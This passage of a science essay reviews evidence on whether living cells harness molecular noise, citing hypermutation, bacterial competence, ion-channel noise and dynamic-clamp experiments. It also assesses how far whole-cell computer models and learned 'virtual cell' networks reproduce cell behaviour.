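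Chemists have also simulated a circular system of reactions that makes its own catalysts. It begins with three food molecules, S, T and U. A catalyst made of all three, STU, speeds up the reactions that join S to T and S to U. The second product, SU, is also a catalyst, and speeds up the reaction that adds U to ST to make more STU. Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues simulated the system in 2010 with catalysts that steadily decayed, and it kept itself going. It could recover after losing all of one catalyst, but it collapsed if it began with too little of both.

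That result bears on what the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls the *starting problem*, as reported by Jaeger and colleagues. If each component needs the others before it can work, none can start. Real cells avoid this by inheriting working components from a parent cell. A simulation can likewise start with some catalyst already present, as this one did.

### What the construction leaves open

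The 2009 construction by Mossio, Longo and Stewart shows that closure to efficient causation is computable when treated as a pattern of which component produces which. They suggested that this pattern might not include everything that matters about living things, and that a richer definition of life could raise real obstacles to computation. The construction leaves that question open. Roli and colleagues accept that a computer can model Rosen's diagram in this way, but maintain that some behaviour of organisms will always lie outside any given model.

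Jaeger and colleagues adopt a richer definition proposed by Hofmeyr, in which a cell still produces all its own efficient causes, but the form of its components can vary and pass to its descendants. This allows the circle to evolve, whereas the simulated system of S, T and U can only make the same few molecules. But a program can also change its own rules at random and keep the versions that survive, so variation alone does not rule out a computational model.

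The construction also leaves open whether a program that models self-production produces itself. When the simulated STU helps to make SU, numbers in a computer's memory change, but the computer does not repair its chip. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands make a related distinction with the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that controls a steam engine's speed. Engineers can describe the governor with equations and simulate it, but the governor itself works by its physical design and does not calculate anything. Similarly, an algorithm might reproduce everything a cell does without producing itself. It would then fail to realise self-production, and a theorem about computability cannot show whether agency requires this kind of realisation.

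Longo co-wrote both the construction and the paper about the swim bladder, and he and his co-authors reconcile them in the later paper. They consider a circle *in* the definitions harmless. For example, a river shapes its banks while the banks direct the river, and physicists can write equations for both because they know which variables to use. They put the 2009 account of metabolism in the same category. They object to a circle *of* the definitions, in which an organism and its surroundings together create new variables that nobody could have written into the equations beforehand.

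Longo and colleagues treat self-production as computable and argue that no law governs evolution because its possibilities cannot be listed. In discussing AI, Roli and colleagues rely instead on self-production. They say that an algorithm cannot find new uses unless it has goals of its own, and that only a self-producing system has such goals.

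## Biological experiments: what cells and animals do with molecular noise

Premise 2 is that organisms use the unpredictable motion of their molecules. Experiments support this well for some cells. Noise changes what bacteria and neurons do, and in a few cases biologists know which enzyme or brain region an organism uses to raise or lower variation. But when two neuroscientists blocked the main source of electrical noise in living neurons, the neurons lost their rhythm, and feeding in noise from a computer restored it.

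### The harnessing hypothesis

The Nobles describe harnessing as a process that an organism can repeat. When the organism faces a challenge, such as an infection or food that is out of reach, it produces random variation or increases the variation it already has. Some process, called a comparator, then measures how well each variant meets the challenge. The organism keeps a variant that fits, and if none fits well enough, it varies the best ones again.

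Keeping partial successes matters as much as producing variants. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* argues that stochasticity everywhere would be destructive, and that organisms need some "hold" on what already works. A lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, illustrates the difference. Someone who spins all ten dials at random needs 10 billion spins on average to open it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, and the person leaves it there while spinning the rest, the average falls to about 28.

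Ellis and Kopel likewise think that molecular randomness supplies variants, from which the organism selects by higher-level criteria. The result can then be reliable even though the variants are random. For example, an immunologist can predict that most people will make antibodies after vaccination, but not the exact sequences of those antibodies.

The Nobles' model case is the antibody gene. They conjecture that nervous systems find solutions to problems by the same process, but they do not identify a comparator in nervous systems that anyone has measured.

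An experiment may show that noise affects a cell without showing that the cell regulates the noise. Even showing both would not establish that the noise has to come from molecules. Testing that would require replacing the molecular noise with noise from another source.

### How an antibody gene mutates

According to Noble, the chemistry of DNA copying alone makes about one error in 10<sup>4</sup> letters, and the cell's correction processes reduce this to about one in 10<sup>10</sup>. In a genome of 3 billion letters, that lowers the number of errors per copy from 300,000 to fewer than one. He argues that correction gives the organism control over its errors, and that the immune system uses this control to produce hypermutation by reducing correction in part of the antibody gene. Noble and Bourret repeat the argument in 2026.

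Immunologists have found that the immune system also damages the gene deliberately, in the sense that it has an enzyme for the job. The process, called somatic hypermutation, takes place in B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies:

1. A B cell whose antibody binds the invader, perhaps weakly, joins a germinal centre, a temporary cluster of cells in a lymph node or the spleen, and divides rapidly.
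2. While the cell is reading its antibody gene, an enzyme called AID converts a C in the DNA into a U, a letter that normally occurs only in RNA. AID prefers certain short sequences, but chance determines which C it converts on a given occasion.
3. If the cell copies its DNA before repairing the U, the copying machinery treats it as a T, and the C becomes a T for good.
4. If repair enzymes remove the U first, error-prone copying enzymes often fill the gap, which can also change the letters nearby.
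5. The cell puts the altered antibody on its surface and competes with other B cells to collect pieces of the invader. Cells that collect more get stronger growth signals from helper T cells, and they return to divide and mutate again. Most of the others die.

Biologists usually estimate that the variable parts of an antibody's two genes mutate at a rate of about one per thousand letters per division. These parts total about 700 letters, so a cell acquires a mutation there in roughly half of its divisions. At Noble's corrected rate of one in 10<sup>10</sup>, it would acquire one there about every 14 million divisions. The higher rate must be targeted to these parts, because a cell that mutated its whole genome this fast would acquire about 6 million mutations per division.

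The mutations do help the animal. AID also switches B cells from one class of antibody to another, so removing it does not isolate the effect of hypermutation. In 2011 Min Wei and colleagues bred mice with a single change in AID that largely prevented hypermutation but left class switching mostly intact. The mice had more bacteria in their small intestines than normal mice and weaker protection against cholera toxin.

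Two experiments from 2025 suggest that the immune system controls hypermutation more finely than biologists had thought. If every division carried the same risk of mutation, most descendants of a successful B cell would soon have worse antibodies, because harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones. After six divisions at the usual rate, only about one of its 64 descendants would still have the original sequence. Julia Merkenschlager and colleagues found in vaccinated mice that the B cells with the best antibodies divide more but mutate less per division. Juhee Pae and colleagues found that B cells largely suspend hypermutation during rapid bursts of division, when several generations pass before any test of the antibody. These cells skip the brief resting phase in which hypermutation normally occurs.

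The immune system controls when hypermutation happens, roughly where, and how much, but not which mutation comes next, so it has to make many useless antibodies to find a few good ones. The targeting is also imperfect. AID sometimes damages other genes, and some of this damage contributes to B cell cancers.

Noble also cites bacteria that mutate faster under stress. In 2005 Ryan Cirz and colleagues altered *E. coli* so that DNA damage could no longer switch on its error-prone copying enzymes. In mice treated with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, ordinary *E. coli* evolved resistance, but the altered strain did not. This is weaker evidence for harnessing than the antibody gene is, because the mutations can fall anywhere in the genome. The enzymes also help the cell copy past damaged DNA, so the extra mutations may be a side effect of surviving the antibiotic.

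Variation in an antibody gene can also arise outside a B cell. In 2000 Eric Boder, Katarina Midelfort and Dane Wittrup copied the gene for an antibody fragment in a test tube under conditions that caused errors. They put the variants into yeast, picked out the cells whose fragments bound a target dye most tightly, and repeated the cycle. After four rounds, the best fragments bound more than 10,000 times as tightly as the original. The researchers chose the target and selected the variants, so the yeast was not pursuing a goal of its own, but the improvement did not require AID or a germinal centre.

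### Noise in single bacteria

An *E. coli* bacterium swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It runs when the motors of its flagella (the long filaments that propel it) turn anticlockwise, and tumbles when some of them turn clockwise. In 2004 Ekaterina Korobkova and colleagues attached a tiny bead to one flagellum on each bacterium they studied, and recorded the motor's direction over long periods in unchanging surroundings.

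Korobkova and colleagues found that bacterial motors had many more long runs than they would if their chance of switching were the same in every second. With a constant chance and runs averaging one second, only one run in 22,000 would last longer than ten seconds. The chance of switching drifted slowly up and down in each bacterium because the activity of its internal signalling network drifted. Averaging over a whole population hid this effect, since the bacteria did not drift together.

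Korobkova and colleagues then made bacteria produce more CheR, a signalling protein. The slow drift shrank, and run lengths came close to the pattern expected from a constant chance of switching. The amount of this one protein therefore sets the level of behavioural noise. They suggested that evolution had favoured the variability, because a mixture of short and long runs may help a bacterium explore when it has no gradient to follow. But the researchers themselves changed the level of CheR, and the experiment did not show that a bacterium adjusts it to suit a challenge.

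Noise in the same signalling network may also make *E. coli* worse at sensing food. Henry Mattingly and colleagues reported in 2024 that the network captures about a hundredth as much information about changing food levels as an ideal detector that registered every arriving molecule. The random arrival of food molecules therefore doesn't set the limit on how well the bacterium senses food, and noise inside the cell is one likely cause of the lost information.

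The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* provides a better test, because two groups reduced its noise in different ways. When food runs short, about 10 to 20 per cent of the cells in a culture enter a state called competence, in which they can take up DNA from their surroundings. A protein called ComK controls the switch and activates its own gene, so once the level of ComK passes a threshold, it rises steeply and the cell becomes competent.

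Hédia Maamar, Arjun Raj and David Dubnau (2007) counted the RNA messages from the *comK* gene in individual cells and found only about one per cell on average. They suspected that chance fluctuations in these messages carried some cells over the threshold. To test this, they changed the gene so that each message yielded less protein, and made the cell produce more messages to compensate. The average level of ComK stayed about the same but its noise fell, and far fewer cells became competent.

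The standard model of protein production shows why this works. Messenger RNAs appear at random moments, and each produces a burst of protein molecules before it decays. If the average burst size is *b*, the variance in the number of molecules is the mean multiplied by (1 + *b*). Suppose cells contain 100 molecules on average and need more than 200 to switch. With an average burst size of 20, about 3 cells in 100 are over the threshold at a given moment, compared with about one in a million when the average is 2. These figures are only an illustration, since the calculation leaves out the fact that ComK also activates its own gene.

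Gürol Süel and colleagues (2007) reduced the noise without changing the gene. They stopped the bacteria from dividing fully, so the cells grew into long filaments that shared their contents. A filament four times as long has about four times as many molecules at the same concentration, which halves the relative size of random fluctuations. The longer the filaments grew, the less often they became competent. Since two different methods of reducing noise had the same effect, noise itself very probably causes cells to become competent.

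In a follow-up experiment, Tolga Çağatay and colleagues (2009) tested whether the noise is useful. They built an alternative genetic circuit that also made *B. subtilis* competent from time to time, but for more uniform periods. Bacteria with the natural, noisier circuit took up DNA successfully over a wider range of DNA concentrations.

This is a clear case of cells using noise, but it lacks part of the Nobles' process because no single cell tries several states and keeps the best. A culture running out of food briefly raises its average production of ComK, which brings more cells within reach of the threshold, and then lowers it again. Each cell ends up either competent or not, and the population benefits from having both kinds.

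### Apparent chance in a virus

Some variation that looks random has causes nobody has measured yet. When the virus phage lambda infects *E. coli*, it usually either multiplies and bursts the cell or inserts its DNA into the bacterium's chromosome and lies dormant. Either outcome can occur in genetically identical cells in the same dish, and biologists long treated this as a textbook example of molecular chance.

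In 2008 François St-Pierre and Drew Endy found that larger cells were more likely to burst. Lanying Zeng and colleagues (2010) then made the viruses fluorescent to count how many had infected each bacterium and follow its fate under a microscope. Their results suggested that each virus inside a cell commits separately, and that the cell survives with dormant virus only if every virus commits to dormancy.

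If each virus has probability *f* of committing to dormancy, the probability that all *m* viruses in a cell commit is *f*<sup>*m*</sup>. For three viruses with *f* = 0.8, this is about 0.51. In the experiment, *f* rose with the number of viruses per unit of cell length, so dormancy was still more common overall in cells with more viruses. Anyone who ignored cell size and the number of viruses would have counted the resulting variation as noise.

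Even when Zeng and colleagues knew a cell's size, they could predict only the probability that a single virus in it would go dormant. The remaining variation may reflect molecular noise or further differences that they did not measure. Still, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about claiming that an organism harnesses randomness when the only evidence is that its behaviour varies.

### Flies, pigeons and songbirds

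Alexander Maye and colleagues (2007) investigated why the behaviour of fruit flies varies. They glued each fly to a device that measured its attempts to turn left or right, and surrounded it with a plain white drum that gave it nothing to steer by. The flies still tried to turn, and their attempts came in clusters separated by unusually long gaps. If their brains simply added random noise to a fixed response, the timing should have resembled the clicks of a Geiger counter.

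They also tried to forecast the turns by finding earlier stretches of a fly's record that resembled the latest one and predicting that what followed them would follow again. Forecasts that relied mainly on the closest matches were better than forecasts that weighted the whole record equally. This is a sign of a nonlinear process, in which a small difference in the brain's state can have a disproportionate effect.

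Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain generates the variation. They could not determine whether the brain amplifies molecular noise or produces irregular behaviour deterministically, since a nonlinear circuit can do either. The experiment therefore supports the view that flies act spontaneously, but does not show that premise 2 explains how.

Animals can learn how unpredictable to be. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* cites several studies in which they did so. In a well-known example from 1985, Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer gave pigeons food for pecking two keys eight times in an order that differed from their most recent sequences. At other times, the same birds received food equally often regardless of the order. They varied their pecking much more when they had to do so to get food.

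Songbirds come closest to the full process that the Nobles conjecture for nervous systems. A young zebra finch babbles before it learns its father's song. In 2005 Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee temporarily silenced LMAN, a small region of the forebrain, in young finches. The birds' songs immediately became much more repetitive, so LMAN supplies much of the variation. Adult males also vary their songs less when they sing to a female, and damage to LMAN largely removes this difference.

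Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard (2007) showed that adult birds can use the small variations that remain. They played a burst of loud noise whenever a Bengalese finch sang a particular syllable below a chosen pitch, and the bird gradually raised the pitch of that syllable. When they instead played the noise over versions above a chosen pitch, the bird lowered it. The bird carries out all the steps, varying its song, detecting which versions go badly and keeping the others. But the experiments don't show where LMAN's variation comes from. It may begin with molecular noise, or with the complicated dynamics of thousands of connected neurons.

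### Noise in ion channels

The link between molecules and nerve signals is clearest in ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane. Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, describes recordings in which single channels open and close at irregular times. The voltage across the membrane changes the probability that a channel is open but does not determine exactly when it opens. According to Braun, attempts to explain the timing by deterministic chaos have failed, and its strong dependence on temperature suggests that Brownian motion is the source.

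Braun's best example of useful noise is the organ with which sharks sense temperature and weak electric fields. The voltage in its receptor cells rises and falls rhythmically, and each peak comes close to the threshold for firing a nerve impulse. Noise determines which peaks cross it. If the rhythm has a period of 25 milliseconds, the gaps between impulses cluster around 25, 50 and 75 milliseconds. A very weak stimulus that moves the peaks slightly closer to the threshold makes impulses noticeably more frequent, so the cell can respond to signals that, without noise, would be too weak to make it fire.

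Noise matters most when few channels are open. *Channel noise in neurons* (White, Rubinstein and Kay, 2000) gives the size of the fluctuations in a current, relative to its average, as √((1 − *p*)/(*Np*)), where *N* is the number of channels and *p* is the probability that each is open. With 10,000 channels and a 1 per cent chance that each is open, about 100 are open at a time and the current typically varies by 10 per cent. With a million channels, it would vary by 1 per cent.

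Stellate cells are in the noisier range. They carry signals from the cortex to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. When a stellate cell's voltage is just below the firing threshold, it wavers several times a second, at theta frequencies. The wavering depends on the persistent sodium current, which flows through channels that can stay active near the threshold. *Noise From Voltage-Gated Ion Channels May Influence Neuronal Dynamics* (White, Klink and colleagues, 1998) estimates that fewer than 10,000 such channels underlie the wavering. If each open channel passes 2 picoamperes and the cell's resistance is 50 megohms, a chance variation of 10 channels shifts the voltage by about 1 millivolt, easily enough to matter near the threshold.

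### Computer noise in a living neuron

Dorval and White (2005) tested this in *Channel Noise is Essential for Perithreshold Oscillations in Entorhinal Stellate Neurons*. They used a drug to block the persistent sodium current in living stellate cells, which also removed the main source of channel noise. They then replaced the blocked channels with virtual ones, using a technique called the dynamic clamp. An electrode measures the cell's voltage, a computer calculates the current the missing channels would pass at that voltage, and the electrode injects it. This loop repeats thousands of times a second, so the cell and the computer continually affect each other.

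Dorval and White compared two kinds of virtual channel. The deterministic kind followed an ordinary differential equation and supplied a smooth current, as if there were so many channels that their flickering averaged out. The stochastic kind followed a similar equation with a random term to represent the flicker. Only the stochastic channels restored the slow voltage fluctuations at theta frequencies to their normal strength, so restoring them required the noise as well as the average current.

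This result supports the Nobles on one point, because a neuron deprived of some of its noise loses part of its normal behaviour. The cells in the deterministic condition still had all their other molecular noise, including the random opening and closing of their other channels, but this was not enough to maintain that behaviour. The noise had to be strong enough and vary with voltage in roughly the right way.

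A program supplied the noise term, so the noise did not have to come from the random motion of molecules in the cell. Laboratory programs normally take such terms from a pseudorandom generator. If this one did, someone with the program, the seed and the record of the cell's voltage could have calculated the virtual channels' whole contribution. The neuron's rhythm would then have depended on noise that was predictable in principle, which molecular noise is not, according to premise 1.

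In models of stellate cells, noise is important only under some conditions. *Stochastically Gating Ion Channels Enable Patterned Spike Firing* finds that a deterministic model accounts for many of the cells' properties when the voltage is well below the threshold. Near the threshold, only a model with random channels reproduces how real cells fire, including their tendency to fire in clusters. In the earlier modelling by White and his co-workers, random channels also made the cell more sensitive to weak rhythmic inputs.

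It is less certain whether the wavering is a true rhythm. Pastoll and Nolan show that a peak at theta frequencies does not require an internal oscillator, because filtered noise can produce one too, just as a wine glass tapped at random moments still rings at its own pitch. If stellate cells work this way, we would expect removing the noise to remove the wavering, and the word "oscillations" in the title of the 2005 paper slightly overstates the result. In the models that Mittal and Narayanan (2022) present in *Heterogeneous stochastic bifurcations explain intrinsic oscillatory patterns in entorhinal cortical stellate cells*, noise instead stabilises oscillations that would otherwise collapse after a slight disturbance. Both explanations fit the substitution result, and neither requires the noise to have a particular physical origin.

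Neurons also limit noise, as the immune system does when it pauses hypermutation. *Resurgent Na+ Current Offers Noise Modulation in Bursting Neurons* used the dynamic clamp on ten brainstem neurons that fire in bursts. Noise made the bursts more irregular, and a brief sodium current that returns after each impulse counteracted this.

### How far the substitution goes

The Nobles could object that the computer was only an artificial part in a living cell. Humans wrote the equation for the virtual channels and set the strength of the noise, copying both from what evolution had already produced. The neuron supplied the threshold, the other currents and the energy. This is true, and the experiment does not show that a computer alone could do what a stellate cell does. But anyone who makes this objection concedes that the living cell's contribution is its organisation, since the cell used the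 noise even when a program supplied it.

The experiment is also far from a test of choice. The stellate cell's wavering voltage is not an attempt to solve a problem, and nothing in the cell compares variants and keeps the best. The antibody gene and the finch's song do involve such a comparison, but no experiment on either has replaced the variation inside the living animal with numbers from a computer.

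Songbirds would allow a sharper test. Researchers could silence LMAN in a finch and use pseudorandom pulses to vary the activity of the neurons that LMAN normally drives. They would then punish low notes, as Tumer and Brainard did, and see whether the bird still learned to raise its pitch. If the bird learned only when LMAN supplied the variation, that would not by itself show that the variation has to come from molecules, because the pulses might have had the wrong timing or strength, which better programming could correct. If the bird learned normally with the pulses, it would be using variation that the experimenters could have computed in advance.

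## Computer models of cells: what they reproduce and what they leave out

Dorval and White replaced one kind of ion channel in a living neuron with a program. Other researchers have tried to simulate a whole cell, which more directly tests premise 4's claim that algorithms cannot supply what living things have. The best of their models match the average behaviour of very simple bacteria on a list of measurements and produce variation between simulated cells, so they already achieve some statistical reproduction. None predicts what an individual cell will do, and none can handle conditions its builders did not provide for. Measurements cannot settle the philosophical question of whether even a perfect simulation would itself be an agent, as realisation requires.

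### Simulating reactions one at a time

Many cell models use an algorithm that the American physicist Daniel Gillespie published in 1976. It simulates reactions among small numbers of molecules, where chance matters. The algorithm stores only a macrostate, the number of copies of each kind of molecule, and gives every reaction a rate, its chance of happening per unit of time. It leaves out where the molecules are and how they collide.

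Suppose a cell makes a protein at a constant rate of *k* = 2 copies a minute, and each copy has a chance of γ = 0.1 per minute of breaking down. A cell with *n* copies then loses γ*n* copies a minute on average. The program repeats two steps:

1. It draws the waiting time until the next event. Events happen at a total rate of *a* = *k* + γ*n*, and the chance that none happens for a time *t* is e<sup>-*at*</sup>. The program picks a random number *u*<sub>1</sub> between 0 and 1 and waits for ln(1/*u*<sub>1</sub>)/*a*.
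2. It chooses the event. Production makes up *k*/*a* of the total rate, so the program picks another random number *u*<sub>2</sub>, adds a copy if *u*<sub>2</sub> is below *k*/*a*, and otherwise removes one.

Here are the first three events of two runs that both start with 20 copies:

| Run | Total rate per minute | *u*<sub>1</sub> | Wait | *u*<sub>2</sub> | *k*/*a* | Copies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
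| A | 4.0 | 0.30 | 18.1 s | 0.62 | 0.50 | 19 |
| A | 3.9 | 0.75 | 4.4 s | 0.41 | 0.51 | 20 |
| A | 4.0 | 0.08 | 37.9 s | 0.87 | 0.50 | 19 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.90 | 1.6 s | 0.12 | 0.50 | 21 |
| B | 4.1 | 0.55 | 8.7 s | 0.33 | 0.49 | 22 |
| B | 4.2 | 0.21 | 22.3 s | 0.71 | 0.48 | 21 |

The runs differ from the first event onwards, but they have the same long-run statistics. Production must balance loss on average, so the mean is *k*/γ, or 20 copies. The count must also rise from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back. If *P*(*n*) is the share of time the cell spends with *n* copies, then *kP*(*n*) = γ(*n* + 1)*P*(*n* + 1). Only the Poisson distribution satisfies this for every *n*. Its variance equals its mean, so the count typically differs from 20 by about 4.5. If each run covers a simulated week, the average count in both runs will usually be within 0.4 of 20, although at any given moment the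 two counts typically differ by about 6.

Adding two reactions to a model, one that makes messenger RNA and one that destroys it, produces bursts of protein and the larger variance that *Bacillus subtilis* relies on to become competent. Biologists repeat the simulation to get the statistics of such models. *Changes in Spo0A~P pulsing frequency control biofilm matrix deactivation*, which applies Gillespie's algorithm to the control of bacterial biofilms, found that 2,000 runs per condition were enough for consistent results. With that many runs, an estimate of a probability near one half is typically off by about one percentage point.

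The same model gives only a short forecast for an individual cell. If a biologist counts 40 copies of the protein now, the model predicts 27 in ten minutes, give or take 5. For an hour from now, it predicts 20, give or take 4.5, the same as for a cell nobody had examined. Forecasts of a protein count can last for minutes, whereas nobody could forecast the cell's individual molecules for more than a fraction of a picosecond. A faster computer would not extend the protein forecasts, because the model contains only the odds of each reaction.

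### From a heart cell to a whole bacterium

Denis Noble built one of the earliest computer models of a living cell. In 1960, as a doctoral student in London, he adapted Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre to model the fibres that carry signals through the heart. The model's four variables were the membrane voltage and three numbers describing how far channels had opened or shut. Noble gave the potassium current two components, one that shrinks as soon as the voltage rises and one that grows slowly. The model cell then produced impulses lasting hundreds of milliseconds, as heart cells do, and fired rhythmically without a built-in clock.

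Noble's equations are deterministic, so they produce this rhythm without noise. They also leave out the calcium current, which physiologists had not yet found in heart cells, and the model's sodium current produces part of the effect that calcium has in real cells. A model can therefore match a cell's behaviour while getting part of the mechanism wrong, and the same may be true of much larger models.

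In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford published the first model of an entire bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. As Martínez and Reyes-Valdés (2018) explain in *On an algorithmic definition for the components of the minimal cell*, the model divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA or making proteins. Each process runs separately for one simulated second, then all of them update 16 shared groups of variables before the next second begins. Some processes use random events and others use deterministic calculations. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the model has nearly 3,000 pages of code and 1,900 parameters taken from over 900 publications.

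*Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that simulating one cell division took 10 hours on a cluster with 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell takes to divide. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that a modified version of the model took about one day on a single core, so the cluster was probably simulating many cells at once, one on each core.

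The Stanford team simulated 128 normal cells, and *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* calls the results "completely consistent" with the measured doubling time, chemical composition and gene activity. This is a fairly weak test, because the team had used data of this kind to set the model's parameters. The team also disabled the genes one at a time, and the model correctly predicted in 79 per cent of cases whether the bacterium needed the gene to survive. But 382 of the 525 genes are known to be essential, so labelling every gene essential would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

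When the model gave the wrong growth rate for a mutant strain, the team could use the error to look for an enzyme whose published speed was wrong. They later remeasured several of these enzymes and found speeds closer to those the model needed to give the right growth rates.

### The minimal cell in space and time

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made an even simpler organism, the 493-gene JCVI-syn3A, by removing genes from a bacterium with a chemically synthesised genome. Thornburg, Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*, assign 143 of the organism's 452 protein-coding genes to metabolism and 212 to processing genetic information. The other 97 include genes whose function nobody knows.

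In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) simulated this cell's chemistry over a complete cycle of growth. Their model treats reactions involving genes and their messages, which exist in small numbers, as random events. It uses ordinary differential equations for the far more numerous small molecules of metabolism. They also built a spatial version, which covered only about the first 20 minutes of the cell's life. It divided the cell into small cubes and treated a molecule's move from one cube to the next as another random reaction. They used microscope images to place the ribosomes, which make proteins.

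Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, extended the spatial model to the whole cell cycle, including division. The team ran 50 simulations, using 15,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Science and Technology Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026). Simulating one 105-minute cycle took up to six days on two processors, about 80 times as long as the real cycle.

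*Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reports that the simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. Thornburg and colleagues' simulation also matched the measured lifetimes of messenger RNAs, the number of ribosomes and the distribution of proteins. Each run produced a different cell, and the model predicts how unequally the two daughter cells share the mother cell's contents.

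DNA sequencing provided another test of the model. A bacterium copies its chromosome starting at the origin and finishing at the terminus, so a growing population contains more copies of the origin than of the terminus. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026) reports a ratio of origin to terminus copies of 1.28 in the model and about 1.2 in real cells.

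Some of this agreement comes from what the modellers put into the model. They assumed that the copying machinery moves at 100 DNA letters a second, a rate based on measurements in related bacteria. At that rate, two copying machines moving in opposite directions around a chromosome of 543,379 letters finish in about 45 minutes, which is how long the simulated cells took to copy it. The modellers also used fluorescence images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grew. The match in cycle length is therefore a less independent test of the model than a prediction from chemistry alone would have been.

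Maytin and colleagues report that the model's builders also had to pull the two copies of its chromosome apart with a "fictitious force" of about 12 piconewtons, which corresponds to nothing in the cell. In their follow-up they removed this force and relied on SMC complexes, ring-shaped proteins that pull DNA into loops. They predicted whether the chromosomes would separate using the product *Nv*τ/*L*, where *N* is the number of complexes, *v* is the speed at which each pulls in DNA, τ is how long it stays attached and *L* is the length of the chromosome. This product is roughly the share of the chromosome that lies in loops. For example, 35 complexes that each pull in 350 letters a second for 75 seconds give a value of about 1.7. Simulated chromosomes generally separated when the value was above 1, with two exceptions among the combinations they tried.

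But the follow-up had to leave out metabolism, and its DNA still packed too tightly and pushed ribosomes towards the edge of the cell, whereas in real cells the two are mixed together. For every two seconds of cell time, the program simulated only microseconds of the DNA's random motion, so the DNA had too little time to spread out. To compensate, Maytin and colleagues temporarily made the DNA three times as thick. They acknowledge that this may hide missing physics, such as the repulsion between electrical charges on the DNA. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* attributes the mixing in real cells to positively charged proteins. According to ScienceBlog, the 2026 whole-cell model also omits the strings of ribosomes that read the same messenger RNA together, so it makes slightly too little of some large proteins.

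### Simulating the forces between molecules

The models described so far need a rate for every reaction. Molecular dynamics instead calculates the forces on all the particles, moves them for a tiny fraction of a second, and repeats. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues assembled a starting structure for all of JCVI-syn3A in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (2023). To reduce the computation, they grouped nearby atoms into beads, using about 560 million beads to represent more than 6 billion atoms. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* puts the chromosome alone at about 34 million atoms, or 7 million beads of this kind. The spatial models of the full cell cycle use about 54,000 much larger beads for the same chromosome.

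*Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model half as wide as the real cell, with 7,193 proteins. The model therefore has about an eighth of the cell's volume and lacks most of its contents.

Nobody is close to simulating a cell's life this way. A typical step for these beads is 20 femtoseconds, so 105 minutes would take about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> steps. At a thousand steps a second, which would be fast for a system this large, the simulation would take 10 million years. It would still not match the course of any particular real cell, because molecular motion is too chaotic.

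### Models that learn from measurements

Since about 2025, "virtual cell" has often meant a neural network that learns from data and contains no explicit chemistry. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released one called State in 2025. Its developers trained it on gene activity in about 170 million untreated cells and more than 100 million cells that experimenters had treated with a drug, a signalling molecule or a genetic change. Given a group of untreated cells and a treatment, State predicts the cells' gene activity afterwards.

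Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) compared several earlier networks of this kind with simple rules. In one test, the networks predicted the effects of boosting two genes at once in human leukaemia cells. None of them beat a rule that assumed the two genes act independently. If boosting one gene doubles the activity of a third gene, and boosting the other triples it, this rule predicts a sixfold increase. The networks were also no better at finding pairs of genes that influence each other's effects than a rule that predicted no change. For genes not altered in the training data, no network consistently beat a rule that predicted the average response to the other alterations.

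Henry Miller and colleagues replied later in 2025 that common scoring methods give high scores for predicting an average, and that some networks beat uninformative rules when the scoring is better calibrated. The original comparison also left out State. The results therefore show that a network can train on millions of cells without learning how two genes combine, but not that learned models must fail. Even an accurate prediction would cover only part of a cell's behaviour, because these networks mostly predict gene activity and do not follow a cell as it grows and divides.

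### Are there too many interactions to model?

Noble has argued that a full model of the body built up from molecules would face an astronomical number of possible interactions. There are about 5 × 10<sup>289</sup> ways to choose 100 genes out of 30,000, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Kolodkin, Simeonidis and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding complexity in neurodegenerative diseases*, reply that the body's organisation rules out nearly all conceivable interactions.

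Kolodkin and colleagues estimate that the human body has a total of around 10<sup>5</sup> interactions, which they consider manageable. There would be about 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> pairs if each of the 25,000 genes in each of 10<sup>14</sup> cells could interact with every other, but a gene in the liver does not act directly on a gene in the toe. Within one cell, about 1,000 kinds of enzyme each act on perhaps five kinds of small molecule, giving 5,000 interactions. Proteins that switch genes on and off add at least 10,000 more. Cells in an organ influence their neighbours through a limited number of substances, and so do organs.

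Their total is too low for a whole body because it counts the interactions inside only one cell and around only one organ. Their figures of 72 organs with five cell types each give 360 cell types. If each type has 10,000 internal interactions of its own, adding the signals within and between all 72 organs brings the total to about 5.5 million. This is still far below 10<sup>36</sup>, so the correction doesn't change their main point.

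But a few interactions can lead to a vast number of states, which makes a cell hard to simulate even after the interactions are written down. Grego, Dougherty and colleagues (2016), in *Systems Biology for Organotypic Cell Cultures*, give the example of 20 genes that are each either on or off. Together they have about a million possible states, so a table with the chance of moving from each state to every other has about 10<sup>12</sup> entries. Grego and colleagues concluded that the computers of the time could not accurately simulate human biology, even for a single cell.

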